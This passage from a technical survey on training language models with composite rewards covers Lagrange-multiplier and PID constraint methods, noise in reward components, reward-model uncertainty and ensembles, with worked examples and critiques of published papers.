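Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. While the safety score is below d, the bracket is negative and increasing λ lowers L without limit, so a policy that scores below d can't be the solution. Once the score is above d, L is lowest at λ = 0, which leaves only the main reward in L.

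The derivative of L with respect to λ is J₁ − d. Moving λ against this derivative with step size η, and stopping at zero, gives the update:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(d − J₁))

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the measured score is 0.6 and the step size is 0.5. A multiplier of 0.2 then rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, to 0.3. If the next batch scores 0.9, the multiplier falls by 0.05, to 0.25. The same rule applies to an upper limit on a cost, with the signs reversed.

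At each step the policy still trains on a weighted sum, r₀ + λr₁, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant λd. The earlier points about scale therefore still apply. The multiplier, however, must be updated using the raw average score, because standardized scores average zero in every group whatever the policy does.

AdaReward, the rule in *JudgePanel*, also uses targets, but it keeps every weight above a lower bound and lowers the weights very slowly. A Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the component until the policy violates the constraint again. If the multiplier settles above zero, its value is the exchange rate between the component and the main reward, which the designer couldn't state in advance. For example, at λ = 0.25, lowering the threshold by 0.01 would gain about 0.0025 of main reward.

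### Delay, overshoot and damping

The multiplier adds up all past gaps between the threshold and the score. When the score reaches the threshold, the multiplier is near its highest value and continues to push the score up. It comes down only after the score has spent some time above the threshold.

To illustrate the result with a small model, suppose each update changes a safety score by 0.5 × (weight − 0.5). The threshold is 0.8, the step size is 0.5, and the run starts with a score of 0.75 and a multiplier of 0.5. In the last two columns, the weight also includes a correction equal to the current gap, 0.8 minus the score.

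| Update | Score, multiplier only | Weight, multiplier only | Score, with correction | Weight, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

With the multiplier alone, a shortfall of 0.05 turns into an excess of 0.11 and then a shortfall of 0.23. Adding the correction makes the swings die out.

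Engineers know this arrangement as PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) applies it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P × gap + K_I × sum of past gaps + K_D × recent increase in cost)

The ordinary multiplier is the integral term alone, with K_P and K_D set to zero. The proportional term is the correction in the table. It acts as soon as a violation occurs and disappears when the violation ends, which damps the oscillation. In the small model, the oscillation shrinks if K_P is larger than the integral step of 0.5 but not so large that a single correction overshoots.

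The derivative term responds to whether the cost is rising or falling. If a cost with a limit of 0.20 rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the integral term still lowers the weight because the policy is within the limit, while a derivative term with a gain of 1 adds 0.05 to it. The paper counts only increases in cost, so the term resists them without slowing decreases.

The integral term is still necessary because a proportional term alone would leave the score permanently short of its threshold. With a gain of 1, for example, the proportional term can supply a weight of 0.5 only while the score is 0.5 below the threshold. The proportional and derivative terms also pass measurement error directly into the weight. The derivative term is more sensitive to this error because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another.

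### Where a reward stops tracking quality

An early use of multipliers for language models was to keep training from pushing reward scores too high, rather than to enforce safety. A reward model is trained to score text in place of human judges, but past some score, further gains make the text worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this score the proxy point and train the language model to raise each component of the reward to its proxy point but no further.

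They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured word and phrase overlap with the reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell, and the reward value at the peak was that reward's proxy point.

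Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different combination from these separate proxy points. The rewards are correlated, so training on one also moves the other, and the point at which METEOR stops being useful depends on the intent score.

They then compared several ways of using the proxy points as thresholds:

| Method | What it maximizes | Requirement on each reward |
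|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Exactly its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At most its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

When the main reward is closeness to the original model, the untrained policy already maximizes it. The thresholds force the policy to change, and the main reward keeps it from changing more than necessary. With exact targets, a multiplier can become negative. A component that has passed its proxy point then receives a negative weight, and training pushes it back down.

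Moskovitz and colleagues had to adapt the multipliers to noisy training. They limited each multiplier to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for exact targets, and set the main reward's weight so that all the weights added up to 2. They also used little momentum when updating the multipliers, because momentum kept weights high after the policy had met a constraint.

Over five random seeds, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced better text than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. ξ-PPO did slightly better than µ-PPO, probably because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point under µ-PPO. All-PPO did worse, apparently because its main reward conflicts directly with its constraints. The fixed-weight methods got ten tuning runs, as many as the search for proxy points used, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO,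 whose weights suited only the original duration.

Moskovitz and colleagues doubt that fixing the multipliers at their best values would have worked as well. The earlier example with long-winded and terse policies shows why. If brevity has to average at least 0.5, the best solution mixes the two equally. The right multiplier is 1, but at that value both policies score a total of 1.0, so training with a fixed weight would not favor the mixture over either extreme.

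The evidence is limited to one small model, two rewards and automatic measures of quality. The method also needs occasional access to the quality measure it is meant to protect. If people have to judge quality, finding the proxy points becomes expensive.

### Seven fixed weights against one multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used Lagrange multipliers to handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers compared answers on each quality separately, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then trained the language model to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below −d, where d is a safety margin.

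A threshold on cost needs a score with a meaningful zero. Scores from models trained only on comparisons don't have one, because adding a constant to every score leaves all comparisons unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also had each answer labeled safe or harmful, and trained the cost model to give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

"Safe RLHF" first states the constraint for every possible response, then relaxes it to a limit on the average cost because the stricter version could not be enforced. Under the relaxed constraint, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 satisfy a limit of zero, because they average −0.1, even though one response is very harmful.

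To test fixed weights, Dai and colleagues multiplied the cost by 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 before subtracting it from the reward. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The three highest and two lowest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these still improved less than the model trained with the adaptive multiplier.

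Seven weights spread over four orders of magnitude are far enough apart that the search could have missed the best one. A weight of 3 might have done better than 2 or 5, for example, and a multiplier that settles near 3 would find it without further runs. The experiment therefore supports using the multiplier to avoid a search, but it can't show that changing the weight during training beats the best constant weight.

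Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop is weak evidence of the multiplier's own effect, because each round also brought new human judgments, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

### A budget for response length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, give the policy an average token budget B. After each batch, the multiplier changes by the step size times the average overrun:

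new λ = λ + η(average length / B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

Each response earns its correctness score minus a length penalty weighted by the multiplier λ. If responses average 3,000 tokens against a budget of 1,500, the relative overrun is 1, and an update with step size η = 0.002 raises λ by 0.002.

LACONIC defines the cost of a response of length L as its overrun of the budget B, L/B − 1, but sets it to zero below the budget so that all answers within it have the same cost. When the cost was allowed to become negative below the budget, training became unstable. The accuracy of Qwen-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, fell from about 40% to 8%, and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens before it recovered. Liu, Zhao and colleagues explain that any multiplier above zero then rewards further shortening, even of answers that are already short enough. GRPO may make this worse,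 because the multiplier, like any weight, cancels out when all answers in a group have the same correctness score.

The ceiling on λ prevents a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. A correct answer of the maximum length M earns 1 − λ(M/B − 1), where B is the length budget. This reward stays positive as long as λ is less than B/(M − B). With a budget of 1,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.33.

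The most informative experiment replaces the adaptive multiplier with constants, with the same budget of 1,000 tokens and the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

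The adaptive multiplier produced answers nearly as short as a constant of 0.05 did, with accuracy 5.5 points higher. It also produced shorter and more accurate answers than the two smaller constants. One likely reason is that an adaptive multiplier can fall to zero once answers fit the budget, leaving ordinary GRPO, whereas a constant penalty keeps competing with the correctness reward. The smallest constant barely shortened answers, so the cancellation in tied groups seems to have had little effect in these runs.

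After training with a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR reached 50.28% accuracy with an answer length of 2,462 tokens, compared with 51.06% and 5,176 tokens before. Plain GRPO also shortened the answers, because training cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens. On the larger Qwen3-8B, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave 52.23% accuracy and a length of 1,096 tokens, compared with 55.00% and 2,042 tokens with GRPO.

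Test answers exceeded the budget in most of these experiments. DeepScaleR averaged 3,976 tokens on AIME with a budget of 2,000. The constraint applies to the average length over the training prompts, so answers to a harder set of questions can exceed the budget even when the method works.

At a budget of 1,500 tokens, changing the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 kept accuracy between 47.6% and 48.3% and length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. This is encouraging for a single constraint, though the low ceilings on the multiplier, 0.15 and 0.3, also limited how far it could overshoot. The accompanying theory offers little reassurance because it bounds the accuracy lost by ignoring unused budget only at the budget B divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, that allows a loss of 50 percentage points.

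### Convergence of the last policy

Standard theory for multipliers guarantees that the average of all the policies visited during training approaches the solution, but a developer releases only one policy, usually the last. If training alternates between long-winded and terse policies, the last one may violate a brevity limit that their average meets.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the failure with a one-dimensional problem. Let L = xy, where x changes to raise L and y changes to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. A plain update with step size 0.5 adds 0.5y to x and subtracts 0.5x from y. Starting from (1, 0), it moves to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by about 1.12, so the path spirals outwards.

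Their optimistic method adds a prediction to each update:

1. From the current point, take a trial step using the gradients from the previous trial point.
2. Compute the gradients at the new trial point.
3. Return to the current point and take the actual step with those gradients.

The method again starts at (1, 0), which also serves as the previous trial point. The first trial step leads to (1, −0.5), and the gradients there move x to 0.75 and y to −0.5. After four updates, the distance from the solution is 0.56, compared with 1.56 for the plain method.

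Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the optimal solution if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets within some distance of that solution, which depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. That distance may be large in practice, so the theorem explains why prediction should help but doesn't establish how well a given language model will meet its constraints.

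### A fixed penalty for violations

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue against using multipliers at all, because multipliers need tuning, their updates can destabilize training, and their guarantee holds only for the average of the policies across training iterations. They add that developers cannot release this average policy, because averaging a large model's parameters does not produce it.

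Their alternative keeps the penalty constant and applies it only while the average cost exceeds its limit:

objective = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

A limit can be enforced by subtracting λ times the violation from the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to at least R/ε ensures that the best policy for this objective violates the limit by at most ε. That policy scores at least as well as the best policy that obeys the limit, and its reward is at most R higher, so λ times its violation is at most R. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, a λ of 20 is enough. If rewards can be as low as −R, the difference in reward can reach 2R, and the argument needs a λ twice as large.

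With a penalty of 20, the cost determines almost the whole update when the average cost is over the limit, and has no effect otherwise. No weight builds up that later has to come down, but a policy near the limit may switch between two very different updates. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty, which gives up part of the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for the objective. As in *Safe RLHF*, it covers only the average cost, so individual responses may still be harmful.

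Their criticism of the cost model is stronger. Five answers to one prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can then push a harmless answer's cost above zero merely because the other answers are even safer. A multiplier adjusted using these costs enforces the wrong limit. Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone, and human evaluators preferred the resulting system in about 60% of comparisons. They also changed the penalty, so it is unclear which change helped.

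### Several constraints at once

Each constraint needs its own multiplier, and all the multipliers act on the same policy. If two constraints measure nearly the same thing, their multipliers rise together and the effective step size doubles. If their gradients oppose each other, the multipliers can grow with little effect. For example, with gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), raising both multipliers from 1 to 10 still produces no net push on the first parameter, while the push on the second grows from 0.2 to 2.

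Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, argue that these interactions make multiplier methods increasingly sensitive to starting values and tuning as constraints are added. They quote an earlier paper's claim that the tuning can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself". They base their argument on the structure of the method and on earlier work.

Their own method, LOCU, uses gradients at every update to estimate which step would raise the reward most while keeping each constraint within its limit. It does this without multipliers that build up over time. Before solving for the step, it replaces overlapping gradient directions with perpendicular ones, so that near-duplicates don't make the calculation unstable. If the policy already violates a constraint, LOCU looks for a step that reduces the violations without breaking the constraints it still meets.

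On simulated control tasks with narrow limits or strongly linked constraints, LOCU met every constraint but lost about 21% of the return. Competing methods lost 26 to 49% in one setting and 13 to 32% in the other, and they often violated constraints. LOCU needs a separate gradient for every constraint, which takes a lot of computation for a language model, and results on control tasks are weak evidence of whether the benefit would carry over to language models.

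### Choosing a threshold

Some thresholds come from outside training. For example, a token budget can follow from a service's limits on response time or computing cost. For a learned score, the threshold should come from an independent measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) follows Moskovitz and colleagues' procedure with a single learned reward model. It trains a policy on that model without constraints and compares the model's scores with those of a separate "gold" model to find where they diverge.

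A moderate error in the threshold has visible effects. When Moskovitz and colleagues set theirs 10% too low, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When they set it 10% too high, training gave too little weight to staying close to the original model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those from separate runs, so designers should choose the thresholds for correlated components together.

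Finding thresholds this way takes several runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them within one run, using Nelder-Mead, a search method that moves a small set of candidate thresholds towards those with better measured quality. This produced strong results with much less total training, although some searches stopped at a local peak. They caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the first candidates may already have included a good one.

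If a threshold is infeasible, meaning that no policy can meet it, the multiplier rises for as long as training lasts. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 but the policy can't get above 0.7, a step size of 0.5 raises the multiplier by 0.05 per update, and it passes 10 after about 200 updates. If the main reward and the constrained component have equal spread and are uncorrelated, the main reward then supplies only about 1% of the composite reward's variance, and the constraint supplies the rest.

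The same thing can happen temporarily when a policy starts far from a threshold it could reach later. If the score eventually settles at 0.85, a multiplier of 10 falls by only 0.025 per update and needs 400 updates to return to zero. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses this by replacing the sum of past gaps with a weighted average, which can never exceed the largest gap. This makes the method less accurate at the end of training, because the average shrinks to zero once the gaps do, and a constraint that needs a steady weight is then violated again.

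A ceiling also stops the growth, but if the threshold is infeasible, the multiplier settles at the ceiling and becomes a fixed weight that nobody chose for its merits. None of the convergence results covers this case. The proof in *LACONIC* assumes that the policy can meet the budget before the multiplier reaches its ceiling, and Li and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin. A trial run on the constrained component alone shows roughly what score the policy can reach. During the main run, a multiplier that keeps rising or stays at its ceiling after the constrained score has stopped improving suggests that the threshold is infeasible.

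## Handling noisy components

The weighting rules and Lagrange multipliers described so far all rely on the component scores, which contain errors. A unit test can pass a faulty program, and a language model that judges style may give the same answer a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next. The remedy depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic error

A random error changes each time a response is scored and averages zero for every response. It doesn't change the average direction of the policy update, but it makes each update less accurate, which slows training and makes the policy drift randomly. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026), a study of unstable training in language-model agents, proves that even updates consisting only of independent random errors move the parameters away from their starting point. The expected squared distance grows in proportion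 to the number of updates, so after 10,000 updates the parameters are typically about 100 times the length of a single update away.

A systematic error depends on the response in a repeatable way. If a judge adds half a point to every answer with bullet points, the policy learns to write bullet points because they raise its average reward. Sampling more responses does not remove the error, because the judge adds the half point whenever bullet points appear.

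Learned reward models turn random error into systematic error. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Which answers a model overrates is a matter of chance, but once trained, the model repeats its error every time it scores the same answer, and a policy trained on that model can exploit the error.

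### Signal variance and noise variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues split a reward into the average score that a response would get over many scorings and a random error around that average. The variance of the scores in a group then has two parts:

variance of the scores = signal variance + noise variance

The signal variance comes from differences between the responses' average scores. It includes systematic errors, since the extra half point for bullet points is part of the average.

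Suppose a program verifier has a signal variance of 0.04 and no noise, and a judge has a signal variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.15. Their total standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4. DVAO sets weights in proportion to standard deviation, so it gives the judge two thirds of the weight, although only about 6% (0.01/0.16) of the judge's variance is signal. SAW, which divides the standard deviation by the mean, gives the same weights if both components average 0.5.

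The table shows how much of the advantage's variance comes from the judge and how much is noise, if the two components are uncorrelated.

| Rule | Judge's share | Noise's share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores added, as in GRPO and DVAO | 80% | 75% |
| Decoupled normalization, equal weights | 50% | 47% |
| Decoupled normalization, weights proportional to signal standard deviation | 20% | 19% |

The last rule needs an estimate of the noise. If a judge's answers vary, a designer can score the same response several times and use the variance of those scores as the noise variance. Subtracting it from the total variance gives the signal variance. Repeated scoring also reduces the noise, because averaging n independent scores divides the noise variance by n. Scoring each response four times raises the signal's share of the judge's variance from 6% to 21%. Scoring it sixteen times raises the share to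 52% but takes sixteen times as many judge calls as scoring it once. This method can't detect consistent errors, so a judge that always gives a response the same wrong score has no measurable noise.

### Dividing by a small standard deviation

*RAGEN-2* proves that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies noise when rewards barely vary across responses to a prompt.

1. Each response's distance from the mean reward contains a random error with variance σ².
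2. Dividing the distance by √V turns the variance of that error into σ²/V.
3. The gradient estimate averages over K responses, which divides the variance by K.

The variance of the gradient estimate is therefore at least

(1/K) × (σ²/V) × (average squared length of the responses' gradients)

where a response's gradient is the parameter change that raises its log-probability fastest.

V includes σ², so the ratio σ²/V is the noise's share of the variance and can't exceed 1, but it can grow a great deal during training. If a component has a noise variance of 0.01 and a signal variance of 0.24, the ratio is 0.04. When the policy has nearly mastered the component and the signal variance has fallen to 0.001, the ratio is 0.91, about 23 times as high.

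With a single reward, the division scales signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio within a group stays the same. But the division does harm by making a group with hardly any signal produce an update as large as an informative group's.

Wang, Gui and colleagues study single rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to each component under decoupled normalization. A scoring error can then have as much influence as a correct answer, as in the earlier example of a 0.01 lead in style. If half the responses in a group are correct and the style scores contain only random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, that noise makes up 0.16% of the variance when the raw scores are added and 50% when each component is standardized first.

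The paper also bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which is the length of the true gradient divided by the typical size of the error in its estimate. For a group of G responses, the bound is √G × √V/σ. This is too loose to reveal a noisy component, because when the scores are pure noise, V equals σ² and the bound is √G, although the true ratio is zero. Replacing V with the signal variance gives a tighter bound, which is valid because random errors don't contribute to the true gradient. For the judge in the example, the tighter bound is √(G × 0.01/0.15), so a group needs at least 15 responses before the signal could be as strong as the noise.

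### Keeping the prompts with the most variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues respond to weak signals by dropping prompts. At each update, their filter ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set fraction of the total variance, usually 90%. They argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and bonus for varied output apply with equal strength to every prompt. Where rewards barely vary, these two terms determine the update, and the agent's reasoning shifts towards stock phrases that fit any prompt.

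The paper tests the filter by training Qwen2.5-3B on two games and two kinds of mathematics problem. With PPO, the filter raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%, and on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, from 67.0% to 77.9%. It made almost no difference in mathematics. With GRPO, the best success rate rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban and fell from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake. The paper gives GRPO's average gain over the four tasks as 3.7 points, but the separate results average only 2.4.

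A second experiment tests the role of variance more directly. At every step, the prompts were ranked by variance and split into quarters, and each of four Sokoban runs trained on a different quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the runs succeeded 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the time. Variance was at most 0.2 in the two lower quarters, compared with 4.4 to 5.6 in the highest, so the runs trained on those two quarters had little to learn from.

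These results support the idea behind variance-based weights, that a reward is more useful for training when it varies more. But this holds only while most of the variance is signal. In another test on FrozenLake, Wang, Gui and colleagues made the ice increasingly unpredictable, so that the same decisions could succeed or fail by chance. The filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it between 80% and 100%, where high variance no longer identified the prompts useful for training.

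The filter also needs prompts that differ in variance. In two Sokoban settings where it helped, the standard deviation of the prompts' variances was 1.29 and 1.16 times their mean. In a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by five points, the ratio was 0.33. A trainer can compute this ratio from one batch, but three settings are too few to establish a cut-off.

### Reducing the influence of uncertain scores

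Noise can also differ between responses in the same group, because a reward model may score ordinary answers accurately but unusual ones unreliably. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range for each score, then shrink the advantage according to the range's width.

The model predicts a series of quantiles, which are values that the true reward should fall below with given probabilities. The middle one serves as the score. The method then compares the predictions with held-out data and sets the range wide enough to contain at least 90% of the true rewards there. This technique, conformal prediction, does not require the errors to follow any particular distribution. During policy training, the calculation for a group is as follows:

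1. The noise variance of response i is (width of its range / 1.645)².
2. The signal variance is the variance of the scores in the group minus the average noise variance. A small positive constant keeps it above zero.
3. The reliability of response i is signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of i).
4. The advantage is reliability × (score − group mean) / √(signal variance).

The first step appears to contain a mistake. In a normal distribution, the middle 90% of values spans 2 × 1.645 standard deviations, so the published formula gives four times the correct variance. The second step therefore subtracts too much. If nothing is left, all the advantages in the group shrink almost to zero.

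Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0. With a group mean of 9.0, GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66. Their method shrinks the long answer's advantage because its range is wide.

This adjustment still leaves the concise answer with a negative advantage, because the group mean includes the unreliable score of 20.0 and multiplying by a positive reliability can't change an advantage's sign. Suppose the other three scores are free of noise and the long answer's reliability is 0.05. The long answer's advantage then falls to 0.20, but the concise answer's becomes −0.36, more than twice as negative as before, because the signal variance in the denominator is smaller than the full variance. Excluding the unreliable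 score would lower the mean to 5.3, which is below the concise answer's score.

If all responses have the same noise variance, the formula multiplies the GRPO advantage by the square root of the signal's share of the variance. A designer could apply this factor to each component in a composite reward. In the earlier example, the judge's factor would be √0.0625 = 0.25 and the verifier's would be 1, which would reduce noise to about 5.5% of the advantage's variance. But the judge's signal and noise together would then make up only about 6% of that variance. If the judge is the only measure of safety, the policy would learn almost nothing about safety. An important but noisy component needs to be measured more accurately, for example through repeated scoring, before it can safely be given a weight that reflects its importance.

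The published tests cover only the reward model. Pan and colleagues used three sets of human and AI ratings. For each method, they selected the half of the test answers with the highest estimated certainty and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings the method's scores explained.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling |
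|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The ranges therefore help to identify reliable scores, though the gains over the best competitor are small and each method was tested on a different set of answers, selected by the method itself. The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves it to future work. Policy training would be a harder test because the ranges are calibrated on answers like those in the training data, and a policy moves away from such answers as it trains.

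### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues multiply the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model by the variance of the score, so the policy has to pay more to move towards a response whose score is uncertain. For each response, the ordinary and variance-aware objectives are

ordinary: score − log(π/π₀)

variance-aware: score − σ² × log(π/π₀)

where π is the response's probability under the policy, π₀ its probability under the starting model, and σ² the variance of its score.

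They derive the best policy for the variance-aware objective as

π ∝ π₀ × exp(score / (βσ²))

where β sets the overall strength of the penalty. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, one with a score of 2 and a variance of 4, the other with a score of 1 and a variance of 1. With β = 1, the ordinary penalty gives the first answer a probability of 73%, and this formula gives it 38%. The exact solution is lower still, at 33%. It subtracts a constant from every score before dividing by the variance, and that constant does not cancel when the variances differ, so the published formula is only approximate.

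In a simulation with three actions, the worst action had the most uncertain score. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for variance-aware policies.

To test the method on language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the average score of ten reward models and used the variance between the ten as σ². They trained 80 policies with each penalty and evaluated them with a larger reward model that was not used in training. The average reward did not differ significantly between the ordinary penalty (0.31) and the variance-aware one (0.34), but the share of policies that scored below the starting model was 29% with the ordinary penalty and 5% with the variance-aware one.

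Six further experiments used larger language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of scores to represent disagreement among people. Training used a random value from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The share of policies that scored below the starting model fell in all six experiments, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. The errors in the training reward average zero by construction, so the experiments test protection against random error only.

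The lower risk may instead come from a stronger penalty overall, since policies that stay close to the starting model vary less, whatever keeps them there. With scores from 1 to 100, an answer whose score range is 20 points wide has a variance of 400/12, or about 33. As the objectives are written, the variance-aware penalty on that answer would be about 33 times as strong as the ordinary one. Only a comparison with an equally strong uniform penalty could separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its variance weighting. One result does suggest that differences in uncertainty matter. When the judge's scale narrowed from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainty became more similar across answers, and the ratio of the ordinary policies' variance to that of the variance-aware ones fell from 4.5 to 1.8.

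### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

A group of reward models, like the ten that scored GPT-2's answers, is called an ensemble. Disagreement among its members reveals only the errors they don't share. If every member scores long answers one point too high, the average is also one point too high, but this error causes no disagreement.

Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. For M members, the average score has an error variance of

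σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

while the variance between the members is only σ² × (1 − ρ) on average. With ten members and a correlation of 0.9, the average score has an error variance of 0.91σ², but the disagreement suggests 0.1σ². Adding members hardly helps, because the first term does not shrink.

Ensemble members are likely to make correlated errors when they learn from the same human comparisons or start from the same pretrained model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a common design in which the members are small networks that all read the output of one large language model. If that output doesn't differ between a real citation and an invented one, none of the members can distinguish them.

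Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members can push a policy toward their shared errors, because the penalty lowers the reward for answers that only some members overrate but not for answers that all of them overrate.

Comparing a model's scores with human choices can expose such errors, and *RewardUQ* does this with two measures. The first is the share of all comparisons in which the model is confident that one answer is better but people prefer the other. The model counts as confident when the two answers' score ranges don't overlap, for example when one range is 1.5 to 2.5 and the other is 0.7 to 1.3.

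The second measure checks the implied probabilities. Under the standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. The smallest difference in the example is 0.2 and the largest is 1.8, so the probability should lie between 55% and 86%. If people prefer the first answer in only 45% of such comparisons, the lower bound is ten percentage points too high.

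In the comparison, the size of the reward model and the model it was initialized from affected these measures most. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose language models and could have done better with models already tuned to predict preferences. Even an uncertainty estimate from a soundly derived method therefore has to be checked against human choices, preferably on answers from the policy being trained.

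### Training on judges that disagree

Averaging an ensemble assumes that its members approximate a single correct reward function. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each judge as a possible version of the true reward. Its method, ROSA, is designed to make at least one response in each group do well under every judge.

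For judge k, response i receives credit for how much it raises the best score in the group:

credit = best score in the group − best score without response i

A response's advantage is the average drop in the judges' best scores when that response is removed, weighted by how plausible each judge is. If one judge approves responses A, B and C and an equally plausible judge approves only D, removing any one of A, B or C doesn't change the first judge's best score, so all three get zero. Removing D lowers the second judge's best score from 1 to 0, so D gets an advantage of 0.5. Averaging the judges' scores would have rated all four responses equally.

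GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on MATH problems with a panel of eight judges and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each judge had a target answer for every problem and gave a 1 to responses that matched it. Depending on the noise level, six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the model was not told which. At all three levels, ROSA was more robust to the incorrect judges than ordinary training on the average score. It also beat two cautious methods, which trained on the lowest score from any judge or on the average minus the standard deviation. On problems from AIME 2025, which were not used in training, the model trained with ROSA was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts.

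The cautious methods work when a low score is a sign of danger, but they handle this kind of noise poorly because wrong judges give low scores to correct answers. A single judge with a wrong target gives the correct answer a 0, so the lowest score is 0 even if the other seven judges approve. With three correct judges, the correct answer averages 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.48. The mean minus the standard deviation is then −0.11, which ranks the correct answer below one that no judge approves.

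A drawback of ROSA is that it keeps some probability on every answer that a judge might reward. Suppose three of the eight judges reward the correct answer and the other five each reward a different wrong one. According to the paper's formula for the best policy, a model trained with eight responses per group would give the correct answer only 27% of the time and each wrong answer about 15%. Training on the average score would in principle settle on the correct answer, because more judges reward it than any other. ROSA is therefore better suited to a system that can try several answers and check them than to one that has to answer once.

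This experiment is closer to dynamic weighting than the others, most of which study a single reward, because its eight judges form a composite reward with corrupted components. But the judges' weights are equal and stay fixed throughout. The SAW and DVAO formulas would both raise a component's weight as its random noise increased, and none of these experiments measures how much that would harm a trained policy.

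## Handling components that conflict

Reward components conflict when raising one tends to lower another. Even components free of noise can rank the same responses differently. For example, a careful proof may need to be long, and the most useful answer to a risky question may not be the safest. Training programs check for conflict in the scores of a single response, in comparisons between two responses, or in the gradients.

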